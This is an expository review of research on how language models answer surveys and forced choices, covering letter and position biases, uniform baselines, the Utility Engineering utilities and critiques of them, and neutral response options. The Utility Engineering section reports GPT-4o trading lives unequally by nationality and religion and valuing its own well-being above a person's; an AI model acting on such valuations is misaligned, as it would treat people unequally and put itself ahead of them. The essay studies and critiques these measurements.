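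The researchers explain the tuned models' shift toward liberal and educated groups less convincingly. Before the answer options were shuffled, three large tuned models (Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models) did not show the usual link between a model's similarity to a group and the entropy of that group's answers. The researchers suggest that format biases caused this, and that the shift could be a similar artifact. But Santurkar and colleagues had seen the shift in OpenAI's models, which the researchers left out of the opinion surveys because of the cost. It is therefore still unknown whether the shift would survive full averaging.

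A model that picks every option equally often can also appear to have quite different sympathies on another set of questions. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) measured the total variation distance between a uniform distribution and each group's answers to 59 Pew questions about economic inequality. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.235 for people who called themselves very conservative, 0.250 for Republicans, 0.325 for Democrats and 0.343 for people who called themselves very liberal. On these questions, a model that answered at random would look conservative, because conservatives' answers were spread more evenly across the options.

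### From census facts to opinions

The census questions are arguably a poor test of opinions, because they ask for facts about a person and a language model has no sex, income or health insurance. Asked for "this person's sex" with no further information, a model could reasonably divide its answer evenly. An even split is not reasonable for the question about giving birth, where the best guess is "no". The census experiment therefore shows that the models' letter answers did not reflect well-known facts about the population, which is a different failure from having no opinions.

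The objection is much weaker for the opinion surveys. On both the Pew questions and the international ones, the answers of every model tested were closer to a uniform distribution than to those of any demographic group or country. However, these were all open-weight models from 2024 or earlier, and their answers were taken from first-token probabilities, which often don't match what a tuned model goes on to write.

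Base models match people's survey answers more closely when they answer in their own words. Grief-Albert and colleagues had three base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, continue an interview in which a participant answers a Pew question. The models did not see the answer options, and another model later matched each reply to an option. The average Wasserstein distance from people's answers, which accounts for how far apart options are on the scale, was between 0.42 and 0.46 for the base models and 0.58 for a uniform distribution. The models beat the uniform distribution in 20 of 21 comparisons by this measure, but in only 11 of 21 by total variation distance, which ignores the order of the scale.

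When the interview first established that the participant was, say, a Democrat or a Protestant, the differences between the base models' groups also resembled those between the real groups. The rank correlations were between 0.61 and 0.75, though the differences were only about 70% as large as in people. A model whose answers did not depend on the question would show no differences between groups. When the researchers used first-token probabilities instead, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model did about as badly as a uniform distribution. At least some of the uniformity in the 2023 results may therefore come from the lettered format, and the models may contain more information about public opinion than their lettered answers show. That information is about what people think, and the experiment gives no reason to attribute any of these opinions to the model.

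*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the way groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets, including OpinionQA. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means one no better than a uniform distribution. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from first-token probabilities. The best base model scored only 15.9, so the probabilities it gave to the answer letters contained only a little information about people's answers.

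The tuned models, which stated their predictions as percentages, did better than base models on questions where people largely agreed, but worse where people were most divided. Hu and colleagues attribute this to tuning, which teaches a model to concentrate on a single answer. But the base models' advantage could also come partly from spreading their answers evenly, which scores best on questions that divide people evenly.

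### Newer tuned models and the single answer

Recent tuned models often give much less varied answers than people do. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model answered 20 OpinionQA questions in the role of each of five people. In 57 of the 100 combinations of question and role, the model gave the same answer in all 50 attempts. The average entropy was 9% of the maximum. Even when asked to choose evenly among the numbers 1 to 5, the model gave one number 94% of the time.

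*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) describes a milder version of the problem on a five-point scale that measures how much people insist on the best option. People's answers had an average entropy of 2.20 bits, close to the maximum of 2.32, compared with 1.24 for model answers generated without a description of a person. About 60% of these model answers were at the midpoint, and none were at 2 or 4. In the census result, by contrast, the models' answers were usually more evenly spread than people's.

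These results do not by themselves contradict the earlier study, which also found low entropy in small models before averaging. A model that gives the same answer 50 times to one prompt may be following the option's content or its letter. Repeating the prompt more times cannot show which, but averaging over option orders can, because entropy would stay near 0 if the model follows the content and rise to 1 if it follows the letter.

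Experiments that vary the option order suggest that the bias toward "A" is much weaker in the leading models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave Claude, Gemini and GPT models choices about nuclear policy with the options in random order. On one set of two-option questions, Claude chose "A" 45.3% of the time, Gemini 50.1% and GPT 38.2%, so the A-bias calculated from the paper's counts was −0.05, 0.00 and −0.12. A model that always answered "A" to such questions would have an A-bias of 0.5. On another two-option set, Claude and GPT were both within 0.25 percentage points of 50%. With five options, Claude's A-bias was +0.02. An average near zero could still hide opposite biases on different questions, and choices between concrete policies may draw on a model's knowledge more than poll questions do.

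Summary statistics can also understate an order effect. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose among ten responses to each of 2,182 dilemmas, with each response reflecting the values of a different region. The paper calls the position effects negligible because Cramér's V, a standard measure of association, was below 0.10 for every region. Yet about 15.6% of the choices of the Confucian Asian response came when it was listed first, more than one and a half times the 10% expected without position bias. Averaging over positions would remove this effect from the overall totals, but results from a single order would still be distorted.

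Some answers clearly follow the content. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) had models respond, on a scale from −2 to +2, to the statement that climate change is an important problem to address and to its negation. GPT-4o mini gave the statement +2.00 and the negation −2.00, and Llama 3.1 8B gave them +2.00 and −1.93, with little or no variation between repeated answers. A model that always chose the same point on the scale would have given both the same score. But few questions are this one-sided, and format affects answers least when a model has a firm view.

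*Navigating the digital spectrum* gave each model the Political Compass test in 300 combinations of option order, labels, wording and language, and averaged the scores. Under this design, a model that guesses at random, prefers one letter or always picks the first option ends up at the center of the compass. Most of the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models still came out on the libertarian left, while the smallest were near the center. The paper warns against calling those small models centrist, since they would also score there if they responded only weakly to the content.

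They also calculated that the score of a random answerer taking the test once has a standard deviation of about 2 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis, both of which run from −10 to 10. So a model with no political leaning could easily score 2 points to the left on a single run. Averaging over many runs solves this problem and removes position and letter effects, but not the effect of a tendency to agree. The lean that remains in the larger models is therefore good evidence that they don't answer uniformly at random, but weaker evidence that they hold a political view.

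Order effects are easier to train away in a model specialized for answering surveys. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on people's survey answers and then shuffled the options in the test questions. Shuffling lowered the model's scores for matching people, originally between 0.78 and 0.89, by 0.02 to 0.08. The drop was small compared with the gain from fine-tuning, but such a model is designed to reproduce the opinions in its training data.

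### Similarity scores since 2023

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), GPT-5 had the highest average alignment with the populations of different countries, at 0.8621. Interpreting this score requires knowing what a uniform distribution of answers would score on the same questions. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) does include a uniform distribution, but treats it as the upper bound on a model's error. Ten of the models tested by Hu and colleagues had larger errors than that. In the experiment by Grief-Albert and colleagues, the tuned models' free-text answers were too similar to one another, and had a total variation distance of 0.37 to 0.46 from people's answers, compared with 0.27 for a uniform distribution.

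Many value tests still present the options in a single order. Didenko and colleagues scored 20 models, including GPT-5, by how often they chose one of two value poles. They always used the same option order, after a pilot test had shown no substantial order effect, although they did not record the size of that test. An automatic check identified the scored pole in 141 items, and it was the second option in 129 of them. A model that always chose the second option would therefore score 91% on those items. A weaker bias toward the second option would raise a model's score by less, and it would be impossible to tell this from a difference in values using these data. Didenko and colleagues plan to repeat the test in both orders.

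The right baseline depends on how a study defines similarity. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* compares each European respondent's answers with a model's most common answer in 20 attempts. That answer is a single point on the scale, so the baseline equivalent to the uniform answerer is a model that always chooses the midpoint. Ten commercial models from 2025 and 2026 gave answers closer to those of richer and more educated people, and closer to Swedes' than to Bulgarians' by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers checked whether people who avoid extreme answers seem more similar to every model, and concluded that this does not explain their main findings. That makes the group differences harder to dismiss than OpinionQA's. But the researchers did not reverse the scales, so they could not tell whether the models would still have been as close to the Swedes if the numbers had run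 the other way.

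## Does always picking "A" show indifference or the lack of a preference?

Always picking "A" shows that the content of the options did not outweigh the effect of the format. A model may answer this way if it values both options equally, has a weak preference, or has no settled view. The question became important when Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used forced choices in *Utility Engineering* to argue that large models have coherent values, and readers pointed out that the order of the options often decided the choice. Mazeika and colleagues replied that models use a fixed letter to express indifference. Most of their evidence is equally consistent with a habit of favoring one letter or position.

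### From forced choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They presented two outcomes to a model as "Option A" and "Option B", asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times at temperature 1, swapped the two outcomes, asked again, and counted how often the model chose each outcome across both orders.

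The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They started with a random selection and used the answers to estimate a utility for every outcome. They then chose new pairs with similar estimated utilities, made up of outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons so far. This saves queries, because a choice with a predictable answer, such as one between a kayak and an asteroid strike, adds little information. It also fills the data with close choices, where position and label effects are strongest.

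They then fitted a random utility model of a kind that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with a variance σ², following a normal distribution, and the outcome with the higher utility on a given occasion wins. The probability that a model picks outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then

P(1 over 2) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which is 0.5 at zero and rises toward 1. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, outcome 1 wins 76% of the time. If both variances are 0.1, it wins 99% of the time. When the means are equal, each outcome wins half the time, whatever the variances.

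Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on choices left out of the fit. Across 23 models, the utilities predicted these choices better for more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of random triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

The formula has no term for the options' order or letters, so a model that answers "A" in both orders counts as indifferent between the two outcomes.

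### The case for indifference

Mazeika and colleagues defend this treatment in an appendix. A forced choice doesn't allow a tie, so a model without a preference must still name a letter. It could choose at random or name the same letter for every tie. Naming the same letter would look like a strong order effect, but averaging the two orders would give 50%, the right value for a tie.

In their data, order effects appeared mainly where models had no clear preference, and were rarer in more capable models, which were more decisive. Each model also leaned consistently toward one answer. In a random sample of pairs with no clear preference, GPT-4o usually favored "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B".

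Their best example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o chose the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000, answered "A" in both orders when it was $3,000, and chose the money in both orders when it was $10,000. A model that ignored the content would not switch from the car to the money as the sum grew. This is good evidence against the view that GPT-4o's order effects prove it has no preferences at all.

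Finally, they fitted utility models with and without averaging over the two option orders. Averaging improved predictions of held-out choices across a wide range of models, which they call strong evidence that always picking the same letter is a learned way to indicate neutrality.

### The same evidence under a position habit

If GPT-4o instead added a constant bonus to option "A", like the offset in Huang's logistic model of yes-no answers, order effects would appear mainly in close choices and would always run in the same direction.

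The answers about the car also fit this account. The table assumes that the bonus is worth a factor of two in money, so the model picks "A" in both orders when the sum is between half and twice what the car is worth to it.

| Value of the car to the model | Sums at which "A" wins in both orders | What the model would choose at $3,000 without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| $2,200 | $1,100 to $4,400 | the money |
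| $3,000 | $1,500 to $6,000 | neither |
| $4,500 | $2,250 to $9,000 | the car |

All three rows reproduce GPT-4o's answers at $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000, but only the second describes a model that is indifferent at $3,000. The example also does not show how wide the range is. It must contain $3,000 but could run from $2,900 to $3,100 or from $1,100 to $9,900.

The width matters because only one sum of money can be worth exactly as much as a car. If the model were indifferent between the car and $1,100, and also between the car and $9,900, it would value the two sums equally. But it presumably prefers $9,900. A wide range therefore means that the bonus hides preferences, or that the model has no precise view of what a car is worth.

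Philosophers use a small improvement to tell an exact tie from an unsettled comparison. Someone who is exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000 should take the money once it rises to $3,100. If the extra $100 doesn't settle the choice, the two options were not exactly equal. A defender of the indifference account could reply that people also fail to notice small differences, so "A" may mean "close enough". That is reasonable, but then an average of 50% would no longer show that the two utilities are equal.

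Averaging the two orders improves prediction whether the model is expressing a tie or merely favors "A", so the improvement does not show which is true either. If a researcher asks about each pair in only one order, the bonus for "A" is mistaken for higher utility, which adds noise to both the utilities and the held-out choices they are supposed to predict. Averaging removes most of that noise in both cases.

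Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the utilities depended on the labels. They replaced "A" and "B" with pairs such as "Red" and "Blue", "1" and "2" or "X" and "Y", and the utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. They also correlated strongly across seven languages and several wordings of the question. These checks show that the broad ranking is stable, but they are weaker evidence about close choices. The outcomes range from a kayak to a global disaster, so the correlation would stay high even if many neighboring outcomes swapped ranks.

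### Exchange rates between lives

Close choices matter more when researchers use utilities to work out how much of one thing a model would trade for another. Mazeika and colleagues did this with outcomes that describe different quantities of the same good, such as the number of people from one country whose lives are saved. For each good, they fitted a curve

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the quantity, and left out goods that the curve fitted poorly. The exchange rate is the ratio of the quantities at which two goods have the same utility. If both goods have the same slope a, one unit of the first is worth

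e^((b₁ − b₂) / a)

units of the second. With a slope of 0.2, a gap of 0.1 between b₁ and b₂ gives an exchange rate of about 1.6, a gap of 0.23 gives 3.2, and a gap of 0.46 gives 10. Small shifts in the estimated utilities can therefore turn into large differences in the exchange rate.

By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Much of the attention to the paper focused on these results.

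In an online discussion of the paper, a critic reran some of the experiments with the published code. The critic argued that a model could read the prompt as a choice between two pieces of news, since the prompt doesn't state that the people in the other option will die. The critic therefore reworded each option to state that one group lived and the other died. The table gives GPT-4o's valuations before and after the change, with a Japanese life and an atheist's life as the reference points.

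| Life saved | Reference | Original wording | Both consequences stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian | Japanese = 1 | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| American | Japanese = 1 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim | Atheist = 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian | Atheist = 1 | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The ranking stayed the same, but the differences shrank. In the critic's run, one Japanese life was worth 6.2 American lives with the original wording and 1.7 with the new wording. The critic concluded that the numbers depend heavily on how one asks, and doubted that a model has one utility function for all contexts.

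The paper's first author replied that the prompts are meant to ask about states of the world relative to a normal baseline, so mentioning the deaths changes which states are described. The critic answered that this is not what most people understand by the value of a life. The first author later argued that the prompt about terminal illness already implies a choice between the two groups. This is hard to reconcile with the critic's result, because spelling out something the model already understood should not have changed the valuations so much.

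The author also conceded that the models have no single utility function, and mentioned new results in which reasoning before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. The ten-to-one ratio therefore describes GPT-4o's immediate one-letter answers to one wording. It may still show something undesirable about those answers, but it does not predict what GPT-4o would do if lives depended on its decision.

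The author and the critic came closer to agreement on order effects. The critic had found that GPT-4o-mini chose $30 over saving one person's life 68% of the time in one order, but chose to save the life more than 99.9% of the time in the other. The author could not reproduce the preference for the money, and the critic's results then varied from run to run, so the percentages are unreliable. The critic had also suggested treating a place in the list as an outcome with its own utility, to show how many lives or dollars the favored place is worth. After the author pointed to the appendix, the critic found the neutrality argument sensible and was no longer sure about the suggestion. But the critic also said that a model's position bias can change direction between questions and outweigh its preference for the content.

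### When order overrides a preference

A model loses nothing by using position to break ties, because the options are equally good. If position can override a preference, the model sometimes picks the option it prefers less. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) tried to tell these cases apart by changing the temperature.

At temperature 0, even a modest position effect can decide every choice and hide a weak preference that could show up in the percentages at temperature 1. Yin and colleagues present each pair of options equally often in both orders and classify a preference for X over Y by how often the model chooses X.

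| Class | Share of X at temperature 0 | Share of X at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference | about 100% | above 50% |
| Fragile preference | about 50% | above 50% |
| Indifference | about 50% | 50% |

They illustrate a fragile preference with utilities of 5 for X and 5.1 for Y, and a bonus of 0.2 for whichever comes first. At temperature 0, the model always picks the first option, even though Y has the higher utility. If temperature 1 adds uniform random noise between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's utility, the model picks X 62.5% of the time when X is first, and Y 87.5% of the time when Y is first. Averaged over the two orders, it picks Y 62.5% of the time, which reveals its preference.

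Yin and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on colors for a child's room and on resumes for four professions. They sorted the options into four levels of quality and compared options from the same level. For colors, they chose pairs in which neither option won consistently. At temperature 0, each model picked the same position at least 98% of the time on every one of its color pairs. Under the indifference account, these results would be 12 ties.

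At temperature 1, with 600 comparisons per pair, the model chose one color significantly more often than the other in 8 of the 12 cases. With resumes, it chose one significantly more often in 5 of 12 cases, in one of them 1.5 times as often as the other. A model that always picks the first option at temperature 0 will therefore sometimes pick the option it would choose less often on average.

The preferences were weak, however. GPT-4o-mini's favored color won only 53% to 56% of the comparisons, and the other color was "inferior" only by the model's own choices. A utility model that records such a pair as a tie makes a small error. The bias matters in practice to someone who asks the model once, in one order, which of two applicants to hire.

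The test can also miss preferences. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini picked the second resume in all 192 comparisons between weak resumes. Each resume therefore wins half the time across the two orders, and the test counts this as indifference. But a small preference could hardly affect the choices when one position gets nearly all the probability. First-token probabilities would show such a preference more directly than extra samples.

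The direction of the bias is a more serious problem for the claim that a fixed choice is a sign of "no preference". The table shows how often the models chose the first option at temperature 1, for options of decreasing quality.

| Model and task | Highest quality | Second | Third | Lowest quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, resumes | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, resumes | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
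| Llama 3 8B, resumes | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, colors | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, colors | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

The models mostly chose the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. They answered with colors or names, so letters played no part. If models chose the first option whenever they were indifferent, they should have done so for poor options as well as good ones. Yin and colleagues suggest that models may compare each option with an implicit standard from their training data, but they did not test this. These results fit neither a constant bonus for the first option nor a rule that choosing one particular position always indicates indifference.

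### Choices that fit no single ranking

Averaging the orders and fitting utilities also assumes that the remaining choices follow one ranking plus noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight models. The models compared pairs of jokes, people in traffic dilemmas, cities by population and isotopes by half-life, with 50 items of each kind. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four versions of the instructions, and random letters replaced "A" and "B".

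A random utility model with the same kind of noise for every item obeys strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks x over y 60% of the time and y over z 70% of the time, it must pick x over z at least 70% of the time. Chawla and colleagues measured how far models' choices fell short of this rule and compared the shortfall with what sampling noise would produce. They rejected a single ranking in nearly all cases. For example, when GPT-OSS 20B had to sacrifice one of two people, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

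They then repeated the test separately for each combination of instructions and order. In almost every combination of model and task, the median excess shortfall was still between 1 and 9 percentage points, and every test was statistically significant. They concluded that prompt wording and order could not explain the result.

Fixing the order does not remove a position effect, though. Within each of these separate tests, the item with the lower number in the list of 50 was either always first or always second. Suppose that items 1, 2 and 3 have log-odds scores of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, and that the first item in a prompt gets 1 added to its score. If the lower-numbered item always comes first, the model picks item 1 over item 2 55% of the time, item 2 over item 3 55% of the time, and item 3 over item 1 65% of the time. These preferences form a cycle only because of the bonus for coming first, since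 the original scores rank the items consistently.

The test on the combined data is better evidence because a constant bonus cancels there. But the combined data mix four sets of instructions, so the test cannot rule out that each set produces its own ranking. Averaging the two orders within each set would cancel the bonus without mixing the instructions.

The control for labels is also weaker than it looks, because the published procedure draws two letters for each pair and keeps them for all the prompts about that pair. If a model tends to pick "A" over "Q", the item labeled "A" gains an advantage in that pair, and repeating the question doesn't remove it. Other pairs have other letters, so the advantage varies from pair to pair. This could produce cycles in the model's choices without any conflict in its preferences, and Chawla and colleagues did not test the effect of the letters separately.

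Their result is also weaker evidence against Mazeika and colleagues than it might seem, because Thurstone's formula with a separate variance for each outcome need not obey the strong rule. With means of 1, 0 and −0.1 and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 4, the first outcome beats the second 99% of the time and the second beats the third 52% of the time, but the first beats the third only 71% of the time. That is 28 points below what the strong rule requires, even though the outcomes have a single, consistent ranking. A real cycle, like the one in GPT-OSS's choices, would still contradict the formula. Cycles may have been rarer in *Utility Engineering* because random triples of very different outcomes contain fewer close choices than triples of similar jokes or people.

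Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several internally consistent rankings and that each of its answers follows one of them. A mixture of up to five rankings generally predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking. On the traffic dilemmas, the choices of DeepSeek-R1 14B corresponded to almost five rankings, those of Gemma 4 31B to one, and those of people to 2.6.

A model can give several rankings without having several sets of values. When ranking 50 cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver near the top in some rankings and 41st in the most common one, which is confusion about a fact. But under the proposal, an average of 50% could also mean that half of the answers follow a ranking with X above Y and half follow one with Y above X, with no tie in either ranking.

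### Observations that would separate the readings

Researchers can repeat an unchanged prompt to tell whether a model alternates between opposite rankings or favors a fixed letter. If it alternates between rankings, it answers "A" on some attempts and "B" on others. If it favors a letter, it gives that letter almost every time, so the outcome it chooses rarely changes unless the researcher swaps the options.

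To separate a tie from a hidden preference, a researcher could raise the sum of money offered against the car in small steps. If the model always picks "A" because the options are tied, it should do so only in a narrow range of sums. If a position or label effect hides a preference, a stronger effect should produce a wider range, and the first-token probabilities should change gradually within it. For example, the probability of the car should be higher at $2,250 than at $4,000, even though the model answers "A" at both sums.

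The same idea works without money. A researcher could take the pairs on which a model always answers "A" and use the answer probabilities, averaged over both orders, to calculate which outcome it slightly favors. If the format hides a preference, the favored outcome should also tend to win more of its comparisons with other outcomes. If the model is truly indifferent, the two should be unrelated.

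Tie-breaking should affect only pairs of nearly equal value, while a habit should also shift choices between options that clearly differ. A utility model with a constant for position, fitted to the separate answers from each order, would show whether a model gives up value to follow its position bias. The existing evidence is mixed. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B's bias toward the first portfolio could outweigh too large a difference in expected return to be only tie-breaking. But Qwen 3 14B's bias was far stronger on identical portfolios than on different ones, as expected if the model responds specially to ties.

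The most direct test is to let the model report a tie. If it uses "A" to express indifference, it should switch to "equal preference" on those pairs when that option is available, and keep its other choices. When Khan and colleagues added such an option to GPT-4o's choices between human lives, the apparent valuations changed.

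## What happens when the model may say that it has no preference?

When a question offers a neutral option such as "equal preference", "it depends" or "don't know", many models choose it most of the time. GPT-4o chose it in every comparison between lives from different countries, although it had seemed to rank those countries when forced to choose. But a neutral reply does not establish that a model is indifferent, because training, a vague question or the option's place in the list can also produce one. And when models do pick a side, their choices can be as lopsided as before.

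### No-opinion options in surveys of people

People report having no opinion more often when the question offers that reply. *No Opinion Filters* (1988) counts this among the most reliable findings about question wording. Middle options have a similar effect. In 1981, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser described experiments with questions such as whether marijuana laws should become stricter, become less strict or stay the same. Interviewers offered the middle option to only some respondents, and more people chose it when it was offered. As *Middle alternatives revisited* recounts, the split among people who still chose a side hardly changed, so the middle had drawn about equally from both sides. In other experiments the split did change, though not by much or in a consistent direction.

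Researchers disagree about who chooses these options. Many assumed that a no-opinion option spares people without an opinion from inventing one. Krosnick's account of satisficing predicts that it also attracts people who have an opinion but don't want to work it out. In *The Impact of “No Opinion” Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick and others tested this with nine experiments in three household surveys. Less educated respondents, people who put little effort into the survey and people who answered secretly instead of aloud were the most likely to choose the option. People also chose it more often late in the questionnaire. Offering it did not improve the quality of the answers. So a no-opinion option lowers the share of people who report an opinion and changes which people do.

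*Middle alternatives revisited* asked people directly what they meant by a middle answer. In 2008, interviewers asked 3,113 people in Britain about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food, and followed up with everyone who chose "neither/nor". Depending on the topic, 69% to 84% of these people had no opinion, and only 13% to 26% held a view in the middle. Placing all their answers at the midpoint of a scale would therefore have misrepresented most of them. In a second survey, adding an explicit "don't know" did not reduce the number of "neither/nor" answers. The study deliberately used obscure topics, so the share without an opinion is probably lower on familiar ones.

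### One life from each country

Khan and colleagues suspected that *Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality because the model had no neutral option. They tested GPT-4o on the same 11 countries, also at temperature 1. Their prompt described two states of the world, one in which someone saves the life of a person from one country and one in which the person saved is from another, and asked which GPT-4o preferred. GPT-4o answered on a scale from 1 ("Strongly prefer Option A") to 5 ("Strongly prefer Option B"), where 3 meant "No preference". A second version left out the neutral rating, leaving four points. Every pair of countries appeared three times in each order, for a total of 330 ratings per version.

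Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings into a score from 0 to 1 for each country. On the four-point scale, the scores differed between countries, much as in the original study. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o answered "No preference" in 100% of the comparisons, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences largely result from how the researcher asks for them.

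The result is strong evidence against reading the forced choices as a settled ranking of nationalities, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o values the lives equally. The neutral reply was also the number 3, the middle of a five-point scale, and models tend to choose 3 even when asked only to pick a number from 1 to 5. Khan and colleagues did not include a pair with an obvious answer, such as one life against a thousand, so the experiment does not show that GPT-4o would ever have chosen anything but the midpoint.

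The experiment also compared one life with one life, whereas the original study estimated how many lives from one country the model would trade for one from another. As calculated in the previous section, a utility gap of only 0.46 can produce a ten-to-one exchange rate. With that gap and a variance of 1 for each outcome, the model would choose the favored country in 63% of one-to-one comparisons, and a neutral option could easily hide a preference that weak.

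Suppose a language model's leaning toward X varies from answer to answer, following a normal distribution with mean 0.33 and standard deviation 1. The model picks X when the leaning is above a threshold t, Y when it is below −t, and the neutral option in between. A forced choice corresponds to t = 0.

| Threshold t | Chooses X | Neutral | Chooses Y | X's share of the non-neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
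| 0 (forced choice) | 63% | 0% | 37% | 63% |
| 1 | 25% | 66% | 9% | 73% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 94.3% | 1.0% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 99.99% | under 0.001% | 94% |

The leaning is the same in every row. With a threshold of 4, all 330 ratings would almost certainly be neutral, but the model would still pick X 63% of the time if it had to choose. GPT-4o's answers could therefore come from weak leanings that fall below its threshold for reporting a preference. Those leanings would still affect its answers in any task that requires a choice.

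The experiment only partly tests the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that models express indifference by always choosing the same letter. GPT-4o switched to the neutral option on every pair, so the result cannot show whether it would have kept its choices on pairs that were not tied.

### Twenty-four models and 16 values

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, added neutral options to a comparison between the values models endorse and the choices they make. They tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, which other researchers had derived from the principles Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. The questions about endorsed values asked in the abstract which of two values should generally take priority. Each model answered 1,200 of these questions, which covered every pair of values in both orders and five wordings.

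The choices came from 3,000 dilemmas, such as one in which an AI system monitors a clinical trial and must take one of two actions. Labels on each action list the values that support it. When a model picks an action, the values that support it win and the values behind the other action lose. Mahajan and colleagues turned these wins and losses into a ranking with Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

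In the version with neutral options, "C" meant that both choices were equal and "D" meant that it depends or that the model cannot decide. The models gave one of these replies to between 48.2% and 100% of the abstract questions, and Qwen 3 8B mostly chose "it depends". In the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still mostly picked an action. Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" about 70% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter Mistral 3 models gave neutral replies to nearly everything.

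When both the abstract questions and the dilemmas were forced choices, the rank correlation between the resulting value rankings varied widely across models and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. When only the abstract questions had neutral options, the correlation rose in most models, to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When the dilemmas also had neutral options, it fell to near zero or below for many models. With 16 values, two unrelated rankings have a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 only about 5% of the time, so a correlation of 0.2 is hard to distinguish from no relationship, while 0.7 is clear evidence of one.

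Mahajan and colleagues left the neutral replies out of both rankings, which can explain both changes. In the abstract questions, leaving them out removes the close comparisons, where wording and order decide the answer. In the table above, this raises X's share of the remaining answers from 63% to 73% or 83%. Enough answers also remain, because each value appears in 150 of the 1,200 questions and still has about 50 non-neutral answers at a neutral rate of 66%.

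Leaving out neutral replies to the dilemmas discards much more information. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model that is neutral 98% of the time has only 60 dilemmas left from which to rank 16 values. Each dilemma also sets several values against several others, so one choice reveals little about any of them. A ranking from so few choices is mostly noise, and the correlation falls toward zero even if the model's values have not changed. Noise alone would not make the correlations consistently negative, though. The dilemmas in which a model still chooses an action may be unusual, for example because one action is plainly harmful, and the values attached to the better action there may not be the ones the model generally favors.

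Leaving out neutral replies can also distort a ranking based on many answers. Suppose a model compares 16 values in pairs. It prefers privacy to one value and is neutral between privacy and the other 14. It prefers truthfulness to 12 values, prefers two values to truthfulness, and is neutral between truthfulness and one other. If the values are ranked by their share of wins and neutral replies are left out, privacy scores 100% and truthfulness 86%, so privacy ranks higher.

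| Value | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | Win rate with a tie as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 1 | 0 | 14 | 100% | 53% |
| Truthfulness | 12 | 2 | 1 | 86% | 83% |

When ties are excluded, privacy ranks above truthfulness based on only one comparison. Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral replies because including them would give many values the same rank, but they recommend that later studies model neutrality explicitly.

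Whether more capable models act more in line with their stated values also depends on the format. Among the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability, more capable models had higher correlations between the two rankings when only the abstract questions had neutral options (rank correlation with ability 0.58). The rank correlation with ability did not differ significantly from zero with forced choices throughout (−0.2) or neutral options throughout (−0.04).

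### Tests in which the neutral option matters less

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* that a neutral option has little effect on measured social bias. Their main analysis covers ten open-weight models with 14 to 120 billion parameters and five tests. In the gender questions, a model must pick between a man and a woman, or between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical option, when nothing in the prompt settles the choice. They asked each question in both orders, with 25 answers each, and then repeated the test with a third option, "Prefer not to answer". They measured bias as the gap between the two options' shares of the non-neutral answers, so 0 is an even split and 100 points means that the model always picks the same side.

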